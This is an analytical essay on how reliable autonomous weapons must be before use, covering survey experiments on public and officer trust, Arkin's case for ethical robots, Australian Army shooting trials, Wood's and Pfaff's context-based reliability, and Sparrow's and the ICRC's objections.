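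A separate sample of 300 people, given no figures, guessed that the autonomous drone would misidentify its target about 55 percent of the time and the remote-controlled one about 37 percent. This is some of the best support for publishing a number, because without one people guess, and their guesses are unfavourable to the machine. But the respondents who changed their minds had heard how the autonomous drone compared with one flown by a human pilot. If they had heard only that it was right 95 percent of the time, they would have had to guess the human pilot's accuracy. People in the smaller sample who thought the two risks roughly equal also still tended to prefer the human pilot, so even an accurate comparison does not remove all of the reluctance.

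The effect is probably not limited to Americans. Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?* reports a later experiment in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China by the same three researchers and Anja Dahlmann. Information about the risk of hitting the wrong target affected support similarly in all four countries, although overall support was higher in China.

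Accuracy is only one of the advantages that can increase public support for autonomous weapons. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of research on public attitudes, describes a 2015 American experiment in which 41 percent of participants supported autonomous weapons that were used offensively and were no more effective than the alternatives. Support rose to 61 percent when the weapons protected American soldiers and were more effective.

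### Trust on a questionnaire

All of these people were rating descriptions. Nobody in Lushenko's experiment worked with a machine, saw it make a mistake or had to launch it, and he notes that a survey can't reproduce the anxiety and lack of sleep of a real crisis. The officers were also told the system's precision as a fact. An operator in the field would have the manufacturer's claim, some test results from elsewhere and her own memory of the last few missions, and she might well trust "maximum precision" less if it were the manufacturer's claim.

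The sample is also a problem. Lushenko surveyed officers he could reach, which he calls a convenience sample, and he says that it represents neither the US military as a whole nor its Army and Navy. Each officer gave nine ratings, for a total of more than 800 observations, which makes the averages for these officers more exact but doesn't increase the number of officers surveyed. Their answers were fairly stable. When he showed them the same scenario before and after the nine tasks, the two ratings agreed 87 percent of the time. But the answers all date from a single month in 2023, and officers who have since seen AI improve or fail may answer differently now.

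Officers may support the use of a weapon more than they trust it. *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies* (Lushenko, 2023) describes a separate experiment at the same two colleges, in which officers rated both their trust in a technology and their support for it. They supported AI that made tactical decisions under machine supervision more than they trusted it. Lushenko suspects that officers may feel obliged to embrace forms of warfare that go against their own preferences. If so, an army could field a weapon with its officers' approval well before the weapon was accurate enough for them to trust.

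Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026) reproduces an abstract describing two experiments in which 2,015 Israeli military personnel made combat decisions with a replica of a real AI targeting aid. They tended to reject its recommendations, especially when many civilians were at risk, although researchers had expected people to defer to the machine too readily. They rejected fewer recommendations when these came with explanations. The replica advised a human and could not fire on its own, so the results may not carry over to an autonomous weapon. They suggest, however, that a drone could meet its required accuracy and still go unused if its proposed strikes endangered many civilians and its operator couldn't tell why it had chosen them.

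## The view that a weapon need only do better than a human

Some people would let an army use an autonomous weapon once it makes fewer wrongful strikes than the soldier it would replace. They reason that an army that grounds its drone for failing a fixed standard usually has to send human crews to attack the same targets. If those crews make more mistakes than the drone would have made, people have died because of the standard.

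### Arkin's case for robots that hold their fire

The roboticist Ronald Arkin gives the best-known version of this view in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010). He expects robots to behave better in battle than soldiers, whose record he considers dismal, though not perfectly. A robot feels no fear or anger. It can carry better sensors than human eyes and combine reports from many sources faster than a person could. It need not share the human habit of forcing new information to fit existing beliefs, which Arkin thinks contributed to the USS Vincennes shooting down an Iranian airliner in 1988. It could also monitor the soldiers around it and report any crimes they commit.

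Above all, a robot need not protect itself, so it can wait until it is more certain before it fires. Suppose a soldier at a checkpoint thinks that killing an innocent driver would be exactly as bad as being killed by a hostile one. Under the cost rule for thresholds, he should fire as soon as an attack seems more likely than not. A robot in his place, whose destruction mattered only one-nineteenth as much as the driver's death, should wait until it was 95 percent sure. The advantage shrinks if soldiers are behind the robot, because an attacker it fails to stop may kill them.

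Other defenders value speed. In *Trust in the Machine*, a paper for the Naval War College, US Navy commander Montgomery (2019) imagines a destroyer in the South China Sea whose crew have set its defences to ask permission before firing. When the alarm sounds, they have less than five seconds before supersonic missiles hit. Montgomery argues that American policy rests on outdated assumptions about how much time people have, and on an implied faith that human judgment is superior. Her destroyer has no time for the patience that Arkin admires, so evidence that machines are good at waiting would not support her argument, nor would evidence of their speed support his.

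David Deptula, in *An Operational Perspective on the Ethics of the Use of Autonomous Weapons*, also expects such weapons to make the use of force more ethical, provided that experienced operators who know the law of war employ them. The legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller (2023) argues that critics of autonomous weapons compare them with an idealised soldier who perceives the world accurately and understands it rationally.

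In a later essay, *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant*, Arkin suggests that there may be a moral imperative to use robots if they obey the law of war better than soldiers do. But he thinks robots will meet that standard "not soon and not easily", and only in narrow situations where they work alongside soldiers. He supports a moratorium in the meantime.

His argument assumes that someone knows how often soldiers make mistakes and has compared them with machines on the same task. It also assumes that the machine's errors are no worse in kind than the soldier's, and that averages are the right thing to compare.

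### How often soldiers attack the wrong people

Arkin's main figures come from a 2006 US Army survey of soldiers and marines in Iraq. About 10 percent reported mistreating civilians, by hitting or kicking them or damaging property needlessly, and 17 percent agreed that all noncombatants should be treated as insurgents. The survey measured misconduct and attitudes, but not how often a soldier who is trying to obey the law mistakes a civilian for a fighter, which is the error rate a targeting system would have to beat.

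Individual disasters show how such mistakes happen. *How negligence, systemic issues lead to civilian casualties from U.S. airstrikes* (Schifrin and Rogin) reports that a US drone strike killed ten civilians, seven of them children, three days after an attack killed 13 Americans at Kabul airport in 2021. Officials blamed the mistake on a tendency to see what one expects, according to *‘Confirmation Bias’ Cited in Erroneous Strike That Killed 10 Civilians in Afghanistan* (Mahshie, 2021). In *Under Afghan Skies (3)*, image analysts told a Predator drone crew that a child was near a vehicle the crew was watching. The sensor operator swore and doubted that children would be out at that hour.

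Both cases fit Arkin's account of people bending evidence to fit a belief. But drone crews are not in danger from the people on their screens, so fear for their own lives can't explain these errors. A weapon that doesn't protect itself might therefore still make them.

*Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm* (2022) analyzes thousands of such incidents in Afghanistan, Iraq, Syria, Somalia and Yemen to identify what went wrong in each. In one, a pilot attacked the wrong place because he had matched a reported threat to the location of civilians and friendly troops. A collection of failures can show which mistakes are common, but calculating an error rate also requires knowing how often crews made similar decisions correctly, including decisions to hold fire.

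Even the number of failures is uncertain. The US military's joint study, *Reducing and Mitigating Civilian Casualties* (2010), called itself the first comprehensive assessment of the problem, almost nine years into the war in Afghanistan. In 2022 the RAND Corporation, a research institute, still found "considerable weaknesses" in how the military reviewed reports of civilian casualties, according to Reuters' *Study faults US military on civilian casualties*. After an American aircraft struck a Doctors Without Borders hospital in 2015, US investigators acknowledged 30 deaths, but Small Wars Journal puts the toll at 42 or more. The investigators blamed avoidable human error, to which fatigue, poor planning and failed equipment all contributed, so it is hard to classify the strike as either a human or a machine failure.

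Better recognition also would not prevent every kind of mistake. *Mistakes in War* (2024) sorts the errors of US counterterrorism strikes into several groups. Some crews misidentified the target or failed to notice civilians, and a good classifier might have helped them. Others set off secondary explosions, misjudged how much civilian harm the target justified, or hit people who walked into the area after the weapon had left the aircraft.

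### The Australian Army's shooting experiments

In laboratory studies, researchers know the right answer to every decision, which combat records don't provide. In August and September 2024, a team at the University of New South Wales in Canberra, with Australian Army funding, tested whether AI labels on a screen help people decide when to shoot. *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, by Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues, describes the study in full.

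The participants were 81 trainee officers at the Australian Defence Force Academy, only four of whom had combat experience. Each played a gunner in a shelter, covering a reconnaissance team 500 metres away with a remote-controlled weapon. They could fire, by clicking a mouse, only if they positively identified hostile intent. In some clips, a person in military or civilian clothes came out of a cabin holding a rifle or a camera. In others, a man or a woman carrying a gun or a phone walked past a friendly soldier. The right decision was to shoot only if the person had a rifle or gun.

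The researchers made three versions of each of these scenes, with a correct label, a wrong label or no label. No real AI took part, and the labels imitated a commercial product called Athena AI. Every cadet saw 12 of the 24 clips, each about 20 seconds long. When the labels made no difference to the first 54 cadets, the researchers suspected that the footage was too clear for anyone to need help, so they darkened and blurred it and tested 27 new cadets.

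Correct decisions fell from 77.6 to 69.4 percent, but the labels still had no statistically significant effect. With the blurred footage, the cadets did best, at 72.2 percent, when the labels were wrong. They also felt confident even in their wrong decisions.

Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues offer some explanations in *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?* The briefing had warned the cadets that labels could be wrong, and people tend to trust their own eyes over an unfamiliar tool. Many cadets also said they stopped trusting the AI after its first mistake. Some found the clips slow, and a gunner with only two seconds to decide might rely on a label more.

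The second group was also too small to rule out a real effect. For a uniformed figure with a rifle in the blurred cabin clips, the estimated rate of correct decisions from the statistical model was 87 percent with a wrong label and 70 percent with no label. That 17-point gap is large, but with 27 people it could be due to chance.

The cadets' own errors may matter more to Arkin's argument than the labels do. In the clear cabin clips with wrong labels, the cadets decided correctly an estimated 94 percent of the time when a uniformed figure held a rifle, but only 32 percent when he held a camera. They shot about two out of three people holding the camera. The researchers had chosen one with an odd shape because soldiers do meet unfamiliar objects.

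Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the cadets hesitated to shoot. They report that when shooting was the correct action, the cadets chose correctly 68.9 percent of the time in clear footage and 62.8 percent in blurred footage. Those percentages contradict the model's estimates. They match both the estimates and the overall totals if they are instead the cadets' precision, the share of shots fired that hit an armed person. On that reading, nearly a third of the shots in clear footage hit someone holding a camera or a phone.

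A machine with 75 percent precision on the same clips would beat these cadets, but a quarter of the people it shot would be unarmed. "Better than a human" can therefore be a very low standard, and it varies with which humans are tested and what they are shown.

### Ramos's firefight and the question of the same task

No machine took the Australian test. Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues write that deep learning often outperforms people at specific image tasks when the test closely resembles the training data, but that the target recognition Ukraine put on its drones in 2023 could not yet match a well-trained fighter. These claims can both be true because a soldier's job involves more than classifying images.

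Defenders of autonomous weapons also change the comparison when it suits them. In the Washington Examiner's *Should a robot decide who dies on the battlefield?*, a co-founder of the arms company Anduril asks where the moral high ground is in a landmine. Almost any sensor discriminates between targets better than a mine does, but that comparison is of little use to an army that would otherwise send soldiers. The lawyer Marta Bo, replying to Heller, considers comparing humans with autonomous weapons a flawed basis for claims about accuracy.

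In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) uses a case in which his own judgment failed to argue for human judgment. In August 2009 Ramos was leading a platoon of US Army Rangers in the mountains of Khowst, Afghanistan, twenty hours into a firefight. Radio intercepts indicated the enemy was closing in. His snipers reported movement, his machine-gun team confirmed it, and he authorised them to fire. They hit two fellow Rangers. A bullet wounded one, and a ricochet nearly blinded the other. Ramos immediately told his commander that he had made the decision and was responsible for it.

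Ramos concedes that AI might have changed the outcome by combining the sensor feeds and flagging contradictions. He also accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude, on the open ocean or in orderly airspace. But he objects to letting them make the decision in close ground combat. A child crouching by a road might be playing, hiding, hurt or planting a bomb, and soldiers weigh behaviour and context to work out which. Ramos thinks that a machine comparing pixels with learned patterns "structurally cannot" replace this judgement, however much data it has. He concludes that AI should inform the decision but a person should make it.

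Arkin could take the story as evidence for his side, since an experienced leader with good troops and air support still shot the wrong people. But it isn't clear that a machine would have done better. Every report Ramos had supported the same conclusion, and a weapon given the same reports might have fired too. He lacked information about where his own men were.

His claim about what machines can never do is harder to assess, because one firefight can't establish it. A defender of the better-than-human view would say that understanding a scene matters only if it leads to fewer wrong shots, and would propose a trial. Ramos's alternative also needs a trial. The Australian cadets took little notice of the machine that informed them, although a warning that two reports conflict might be harder to ignore than a label.

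### Errors that no soldier would make

Even if an autonomous weapon did better than a human in a trial, its remaining errors might be ones a person would be unlikely to make. Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues note that changes too small for a person to see can alter what a deep-learning model recognises in an image, and that a few stickers can make a self-driving car misread a stop sign. An enemy could use similar tricks to make a drone attack an ambulance that any soldier would recognise.

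An operator can plan around a gunner's tiredness because she knows what tiredness does to people, but she can't easily plan around a machine failure that nobody has imagined. One reply is that soldiers also fail in ways a machine would not, such as killing out of revenge, and that the victim dies either way. Another is that an army can confine the weapon to conditions in which it has tested it. This second reply is getting harder to rely on because machine learning is spreading into a wider range of operations than older, more bounded systems covered. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), from the US advocacy group ARI, identifies this spread as the most urgent current problem.

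A lack of emotion may not be the safeguard Arkin describes, either. *Crimes of Dispassion* points out that colonial wars, ethnic cleansing and genocide have involved systematic violence. A robot without anger will not massacre a village in revenge, but it will carry out an order to massacre one unless someone has built it to refuse. Arkin acknowledges that armies may be reluctant to give robots a right to refuse orders.

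### Whether an average is the right measure

An army might have 200 human crews who are wrong in 5 percent of their strikes, each for their own reasons. If it replaced them with 200 drones that run identical software and are wrong in only 2 percent, it would make fewer mistakes on average. But if the drones' mistakes nearly always happen when wet roads make lorries look like tanks, all 200 may attack lorries on the first rainy morning before anyone realises what is happening. The human crews would be very unlikely to all make the same mistake at once.

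Defenders can reply that engineers can correct a shared fault in every drone with one update, while an army has to retrain soldiers one by one. Human errors aren't independent either, as when Ramos's snipers and machine-gunners were wrong together. But somebody has to discover the fault first, and armies that review civilian deaths as poorly as RAND found may take a long time to notice it.

An error rate per strike also leaves out the number of strikes. If crews carry out 100 strikes and get 10 percent wrong, 10 strikes are wrongful. If drones halve the error rate but are so cheap and safe to use that the army carries out 300 strikes, 15 are wrongful. Elke Schwarz raises the broader worry in *The Ethics of Responsibility in a World of Military AI* (Ethics & International Affairs). She wants people to ask whether they are heading for a more violent future, instead of what would make a weapon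 legally compliant. A defender can answer that extra strikes might shorten a war or replace shelling that would have killed more people. That may be true in some wars, but a lower error rate doesn't prove it.

*AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) reports that ten autonomous drones killed at least two combatants near Bakhmut, Ukraine, about two years earlier, and that similar machines killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026. It doesn't give the number of strikes or estimate what crewed weapons would have done in their place, so we can't yet calculate a rate to compare with a soldier's. Arkin's robot was supposed to hold its fire when it was unsure, whereas the Ukrainian drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy said of the Bakhmut attack, "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead" in the chosen area.

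## The view that reliability belongs to a use and a user, not to a weapon

A drone that kills everything in a chosen area, as Kokhanovskyy described his, would kill civilians if its operators chose a village, but it might do exactly what they intend if they chose a trench that holds only enemy soldiers. The philosopher Nathan Wood argues in *Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons* (2024) that nobody can call such a weapon reliable or unreliable without saying what it is for, where it will operate and who will use it. He is answering critics who doubt that autonomous weapons can reliably tell combatants from civilians.

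### Wood's argument from the rifle

Wood starts with one of the simplest measures of reliability, how often a rifle jams. A rifle that rarely jams in a laboratory may jam more often in a forest, more often still in a swamp, and most often in a sandy desert. A sandstorm can change the rate within an hour. Another weapon might be less reliable on average but still be the better choice for the terrain it was designed for. A single score from 0 to 1 would hide these differences.

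Wood holds that a system must be predictable to count as reliable, and that how predictable it is depends on who is predicting. A dog's owner can foresee behaviour that would surprise a stranger, and an engineer can predict what a complex machine will do when a layperson could only guess. Reliability therefore depends partly on the user. A trained marine who keeps sand out of a rifle, and clears any that gets in, may get better results in the desert than a novice would in a laboratory. Wood concludes that we should ask whether a system is reliable for task X when user Y employs it.

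The step from predictability to reliability needs some care. An operator's knowledge of her drone doesn't change how it classifies a lorry in the rain, but it may change how often she sends it out in the rain. Suppose the drone performs correctly on 98 percent of missions over open country and 70 percent over towns, whoever launches it. One operator knows this and flies 90 percent of her missions over open country. Another doesn't know and divides his missions equally. Their overall success rates are:

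0.9 × 98% + 0.1 × 70% ≈ 95%

0.5 × 98% + 0.5 × 70% = 84%

The same drone is much more reliable in her hands, although its software never changed. Maintenance works differently, because cleaning a rifle changes how often it jams. Wood's argument still allows the use of figures in both cases. An army that accepted the argument would need more figures, to cover different conditions and crews.

Wood also rejects a direct comparison between machine and soldier. A robotic rifleman would need at least a roboticist, a computer scientist and an armaments specialist, he writes, and their skill would affect how well it fought. The fair comparison is therefore between people using autonomous weapons and people using ordinary ones. For example, an army that wants to clear an enemy trench could shell it or send in an autonomous weapon confined to the trench for a short time. Gunners do not reassess who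 is in the trench between shells, so Wood thinks the autonomous attack may also be permissible without supervision.

That comparison is fair only if the army would otherwise have shelled the trench. If it would have sent infantry, who could have accepted a surrender, the drone would have to meet a higher standard than the one in Wood's example.

### A missile that misbehaves predictably

Anti-radiation missiles destroy radars and jammers. They generally lock on to the strongest radio source in the area they can search ahead of them, and they can't distinguish civilian sources from military ones. If a crew fires one where an airport's radar is transmitting more strongly than an air defence battery's, the missile will head for the airport. Wood says such missiles "predictably misbehave". He blames the crew for negligently using the missile where its known limits made it unsuitable.

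Suppose a missile hits the strongest radar source in an area 99 times out of 100. Where only military radars are transmitting, it is also 99 percent reliable at hitting military radars. Near a more powerful civilian radar, its reliability at hitting military radars falls almost to zero. A buyer who saw only the 99 percent figure would need to ask which task it referred to.

The missile is a convenient example for Wood because its rule fits into one sentence, so any competent crew can foresee the mistake. A drone that has learned to recognise tanks from thousands of pictures follows no rule its operator could write down, so she may be unable to tell which road will cause an error before the error happens.

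### Knowing what a weapon will do and knowing why

Heather Roff and David Danks think this problem limits how far soldiers can trust such weapons. *How to (Not) Trust an Autonomous Weapons System* distinguishes "thin" trust from "thick" trust. Thin trust means knowing what someone or something will do, and it works only in familiar situations. Thick trust means knowing why they will do it, which also helps in unfamiliar situations.

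Soldiers need only thin trust in a rifle, because its behavior has a purely mechanical explanation, but they need thick trust in one another, because battles change quickly and training can't cover every situation. A soldier who knows that her comrade would never abandon the wounded can guess what he will do in a retreat they have never rehearsed.

Roff and Danks write about weapons that can respond to a change of context and plan beyond their immediate goal, which they considered a near-future prospect. Thin trust in such a weapon is hard because it may do something new even in a familiar setting. Thick trust is also hard because the weapon has no human beliefs or desires that a soldier could use to predict its next move. In the Increment interview *Can an autonomous weapons system be trusted?*, Danks imagines ordering a robot to clear a room of hostile forces. He wouldn't know in advance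 how it would move or whom it would treat as hostile.

In a 2018 journal article, *"Trust but Verify"*, Roff and Danks argue that the way armed forces buy, train with and deploy weapons prevents soldiers from developing the deeper trust. They therefore expect greater autonomy to reduce trust, at least in the near future.

Others doubt that soldiers need to know a machine's reasons. RUSI's *Trust in AI*, a paper from a British defence think tank, holds that people can trust AI by having expectations of its behaviour, without attributing intentions or morality to it. Wood (2026) points out in *AI, Trust, and Teaming* that human minds are opaque too, yet people trust one another. But a soldier has spent her life among people and shares many of their fears and aims, and she has neither advantage with a drone.

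Wood does allow for moral trust, which he distinguishes from trust in performance, following Bertram Malle and Daniel Ullman. Trust in performance concerns whether something is capable and reliable, while moral trust concerns whether it is sincere and ethical. A drone that holds back when civilians are near may complete fewer strikes and still deserve more moral trust than one that always attacks. Trust also varies with the mission. Peacekeepers might distrust a highly lethal drone that a unit fighting another army would value.

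### People as handlers

Roff and Danks suggest three changes that might make trust possible, and think armed forces may need all of them. A specialised soldier could act as the weapon's handler, the whole unit could train with it at boot camp or on low-stakes missions, and a new process of development and purchase could make sure everyone understands the weapon. Wood develops the first suggestion in detail, using combat dogs as his model. A dog's handler can't see into its mind, but she knows it well enough to sense when it may misbehave. Wood thinks this kind of familiarity matters more than a technical explanation of each decision.

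The handler of an AI system would join it while it was still in training. She would learn what data it was using, watch its mistakes and try to trick or break it. In the field, an officer could order her to use the system, but it would be her job to halt a strike that put civilians at too much risk. She would also be responsible for what the system did. When there was no time to study data, her gut feeling would serve as a quick check. After the mission, she would help technicians find faults and have a say in any retraining.

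Wood describes several differences between machines and dogs. A fault in networked software can spread to many weapons, whereas a dog's fright affects only that dog. Machines fail because of programming errors, electronic attack or corrupted training data, so the handler has to learn different warning signs. She might also grow too fond of a machine that is meant to be expendable. Wood cites a soldier who ran 164 feet under machine-gun fire to retrieve a robot. Wood suggests pairing handlers with the software, which could move to a new body if the enemy destroyed the old one.

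Wood calls his proposal a sketch, and he has no experiment showing that handlers' gut feelings about machines are accurate. Familiarity can also make people less watchful, as with the experienced pilots who missed more automation failures in the flight simulator.

Armed forces test their working dogs as well as relying on handlers' instincts. The Department of the Army's *Military Working Dog Program* (2007), a regulation since replaced, required each dog and handler to pass a test as a team before any mission, in places like those they would search. Teams looking for explosives had to maintain a detection rate of at least 95 percent, with no more than 10 percent false responses. They had to requalify if the dog changed handlers or the two spent 35 days apart, and couldn't work until they did. Dogs sent to a war zone needed four weeks to acclimatise and train before commanders could expect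 their best work. The Department of the Air Force's *Military Working Dog Program* (2022) also sets a standard of 95 percent for explosives dogs, and normally requires recertification every year or whenever the handler changes.

An army can therefore accept that reliability depends on the user and still require a minimum reliability figure, as long as the figure measures the weapon and its user together. It could test a drone with its operator, as a dog is tested with its handler. It would be sensible to repeat the test after every major software update, since the update may change the drone so much that the operator is in effect working with a new one.

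The patrol dog is a poor precedent for the unsupervised trench attack that Wood defends. The 2007 Army regulation ranked releasing a patrol dog below deadly force because the dog would stop attacking when its handler told it to. It also forbade leaving a dog unattended while it was working. Once a drone is out of radio contact, its operator can't call it off or watch what it does.

### Pfaff's move from reliability to fit

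Anthony Pfaff of the US Army War College also thinks that armies pay too much attention to the machine by itself. In *From Reliability to Fit*, Pfaff (2026) argues that they should judge whether the whole system of people, AI models, data and procedures fits the environment it operates in. He is mainly concerned with AI that helps commanders plan. He accepts reliability as a standard for software that identifies enemy vehicles, because people can in principle check its answers and retrain it if they are wrong.

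A prediction of what the enemy intends is harder to check. A plan may fail even though it was the best one available, and another may succeed although it rested on a chance correlation. Pfaff therefore proposes three things for commanders and their staffs to assess each time they go through a cycle of decisions:

- Representational fit: whether the system detects the relevant information and presents it accurately and intelligibly, without overloading people.
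- Inferential fit: whether people and machines together reach plausible explanations that suit the situation.
- Adaptive fit: whether those explanations lead to timely decisions, and whether feedback improves the next round.

A commander can tell from the result whether the system is good enough for a particular mission, place and time. This resembles Wood's conclusion, but it applies less directly to a weapon. Whether an object on the road is a tank is a question about reliability, but Pfaff has in mind something closer to whether a column of tanks is preparing to attack or trying to withdraw. The answer may determine whether the operator should launch her drone at all.

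Pfaff remarks that predators survive without catching all the prey they chase. That may be a reasonable standard for planning, where a staff can revise a poor guess, but it would be a bad one for a weapon, which can hit the wrong target as well as miss the right one. A drone that mistakes a lorry for a tank kills the driver. Fit is also hard to write into a contract, since two officers could assess the same team and disagree even if both had counted everything correctly.

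### Who decides, and who takes the blame

If every assessment is local, the people who most want to use a weapon may decide that it is good enough. *Measuring Reliability*, a British training card produced with the defence laboratory Dstl, advises project teams to set thresholds for the conditions in which a system is meant to work. It also says that an AI system that replaces people or older equipment must be at least as reliable as they were. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025), each part of the ministry has nominated a senior officer for responsible AI, but the title alone won't help that officer refuse an impatient commander.

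Dog units have a more practical safeguard, which is that handlers don't certify themselves. In the US Air Force, the kennel master tests the dog and handler together, and the installation's commander normally certifies them. When the kennel master is the handler, a trainer runs the test. An army could likewise test a drone in local conditions but leave approval to someone who doesn't need the mission to go ahead.

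Commanders may also be unable to get a reliability figure for local conditions in time. If testers repeated the 59-vehicle test for 95 percent accuracy in every combination of four kinds of weather, five of terrain and three of light, they would need 60 tests and 3,540 vehicles. Testing ten crews separately would take 35,400 vehicles. Even then, the weather could change after launch, and Danks warns that AI systems can be highly reliable in one context yet poor at recognising that the context has changed.

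Instead of the full table, a commander can use a short list of conditions in which the drone and crew have passed, and a rule that keeps the drone grounded in all others. Danks wants a person to examine the weapon and its context before the mission and decide whether to launch it, since nobody may be able to recall it afterwards. This works best for short flights, because the conditions that the operator approved may change while a weapon circles for many hours. Wood's handler could add her gut feeling, but it would help least in unfamiliar surroundings, where Wood says nobody can be sure how the system will behave.

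The more serious danger is that a manufacturer could blame every failure on the user. Wood's own example of a rifle shows why that can be a mistake. When the M-16 jammed in Vietnam, poor maintenance by soldiers explained some of the trouble, but Time's *Defense Powder Pains* traced the underlying problem to the ammunition's powder. The Army had learned in 1964 that DuPont couldn't mass-produce the original powder to the rifle's specifications, and another company had since supplied most of the ammunition with a different propellant. Wood's careful marine could not have fixed a problem with the powder by cleaning his rifle.

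Wood could reply that the people who choose the ammunition are users too, since he already counts those who maintain and arm a weapon among the people who make it reliable. That spreads the blame more fairly, but a manufacturer could still excuse each disaster by citing a new limitation. To prevent this, the army and the manufacturer would have to write down in advance the tasks, conditions and operator training under which they consider the drone reliable, along with the error rate they expect. If a trained operator stayed within those limits and the drone still struck far more ambulances than predicted, they couldn't call it user error. The operator would be answerable for launching the drone outside the limits, but not for a hidden software fault that no operator could have detected.

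## The view that no level is enough, or that none has yet been reached

If a software fault that nobody could have found beforehand makes a drone destroy an ambulance, there may be no one to blame for the deaths. Some people conclude that an army should never launch such a drone. Others object only because these faults are still too common.

Some people oppose autonomous weapons today on principle, and others because they think the technology isn't ready. If a drone never mistook a civilian for a fighter, people who object on principle would still not let it decide to kill anyone. Those who object that the technology isn't ready would no longer have that reason, though they might have others.

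### Sparrow's argument that nobody would be responsible

The philosopher Robert Sparrow set out the best-known argument about blame in *Killer Robots* (2007). He imagines an aircraft controlled by artificial intelligence that deliberately bombs enemy soldiers who have clearly signalled their surrender. If a human pilot did this, a court could try him for a war crime. Sparrow considers who could take the blame when the machine does it:

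- The programmers may have warned the army that the system could attack the wrong people, and they built it to make choices that they couldn't foresee.
- The commander who sent it didn't order the bombing. The more independently the machine chooses its targets, the less fair it is to punish him for its choice.
- The machine can't suffer, so punishing it makes no sense.

Sparrow holds that an army can fight justly only if someone can be held responsible for the deaths it causes. He thinks no one can be held responsible for deaths caused by an autonomous weapon, so he considers using one unethical. He compares it to using child soldiers, who act too independently for their officers to control them fully but are too young to be blamed.

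On this view, lowering the error rate isn't enough. Even if a weapon wrongly killed only one person in a million strikes, nobody could be held responsible for that death.

An army could make the operator or a handler responsible in advance, as Wood suggests. But Sparrow would say that naming someone doesn't make it fair to blame her for a choice she couldn't foresee or control. The philosophers Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller reply in *Just War and Robots' Killings* (2016) that the test should be whether a weapon distributes the risks of war fairly, not whether someone is responsible for what it does. They expect some autonomous weapons to pass. Reliability would matter again under this test, because a weapon that often makes mistakes puts an unfair risk on civilians.

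In other areas, people accept some deaths for which nobody is to blame. A bridge may collapse for a reason no engineer could have known, and nobody concludes that we should stop building bridges. But engineers have a reason to be careful, because they know investigators will look for negligence after a collapse. If everyone involved with a weapon could say the machine had made the choice, they would have less reason to test it properly.

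### Asaro and the case for human judgment

Peter Asaro, a philosopher who helped found a committee of scholars for robot arms control, argues in *On Banning Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2012) that the law already implicitly requires human judgment before anyone takes a life. He relies on due process. If a computer gave the same verdicts as a good judge, a defendant could still complain that no person had considered the case. Asaro thinks people have a similar claim in war, where their lives are at stake.

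Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of more than 200 non-governmental organisations, makes a related argument about dignity, using the term "digital dehumanisation" for treating people as data. A drone that targets people might compare their heat, shape and movement with a stored pattern and fire when the match score passes a threshold, without anyone first recognising the target as a human being.

Moral judgment can also lead a soldier to spare someone he may lawfully kill. In *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), the political theorist Michael Walzer collected accounts by soldiers who had an enemy in their sights and couldn't bring themselves to shoot, because he was taking a bath, lighting a cigarette or holding up his trousers as he ran. These men were all lawful targets, so a perfectly accurate drone would have fired at them.

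Defenders of autonomous weapons answer that soldiers also kill out of hatred. Another reply, from Wood's trench example, is that an operator who sends a drone to a trench for a few minutes has decided almost as much as a gunner who shells it. The objection is stronger when a drone is sent over a town for a whole night. Sparrow concedes in *Robots and Respect* (2016) that the case for autonomous targeting in restricted settings is better than critics usually admit, but he still thinks such targeting may fail to show the enemy respect.

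The disagreement is hardest to resolve if the machine saves lives. Suppose soldiers would wrongly kill ten people in a battle and drones would wrongly kill two. Someone who rejects the drones on principle has to accept eight more deaths. That position is consistent, and many people also reject torture even where it might save lives. But people who hold it should say openly that they accept those deaths. Many instead argue that the drones wouldn't do better, which is a claim about technology rather than principle.

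### What the Red Cross would ban and what it would restrict

The ICRC combines the two kinds of objection. In its 2021 *Position on Autonomous Weapon Systems*, it recommended that states ban:

- autonomous weapons that people design or use to attack human beings
- autonomous weapons whose effects nobody can sufficiently understand, predict and explain

It would allow other autonomous weapons, such as a drone that attacks only tanks, but would have states restrict them through a combination of:

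- limits on targets, for example to objects that are military by nature
- limits on how long, over how wide an area and on what scale a weapon operates
- limits on the situation, for example to places without civilians or civilian objects
- human supervision, with the ability to intervene and switch the weapon off in time

Stop Killer Robots likewise wants a treaty that would ban only autonomous weapons that target people or that people can't meaningfully control, and would regulate the rest.

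The ICRC's proposed ban on unpredictable weapons would no longer cover a weapon if engineers made its effects predictable. Its proposed ban on weapons that attack people rests partly on an ethical concern for humanity, which no technical improvement would remove. It also rests on the difficulty of recognising civilians, the wounded and people who are surrendering, which better technology might reduce.

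Neither ban would outlaw missile defences that navies and armies have used for decades, as long as their effects are predictable. A Patriot battery is meant to hit missiles, not people, so the objection about human dignity doesn't apply. Sparrow's argument could still cover these defences, because investigators also had to work out who was to blame when Patriots shot down friendly aircraft in 2003. He could reply that he meant machines that make their own choices, whereas a Patriot in automatic mode applies rules its makers wrote.

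The tank crew is a harder case because a drone that destroys a tank may kill the three or four people inside, and no one has considered them as individuals either. If dignity requires someone to consider people individually before killing them, it is hard to see why armour should make a difference. Civilians rarely ride in tanks, and a tank is easier to recognise than a fighter, so the ICRC has a good practical reason to treat tanks differently. But that reason comes from the rule of distinction and has little to do with dignity. States drew a similar line in the 1997 treaty against landmines, which bans mines that people set off but not those designed to be set off by vehicles.

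### What Anthropic refused

In 2026 Anthropic refused to let the US military use its large language model, Claude, in fully autonomous weapons, mainly because Claude wasn't reliable enough. American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. The undisputed facts appear in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

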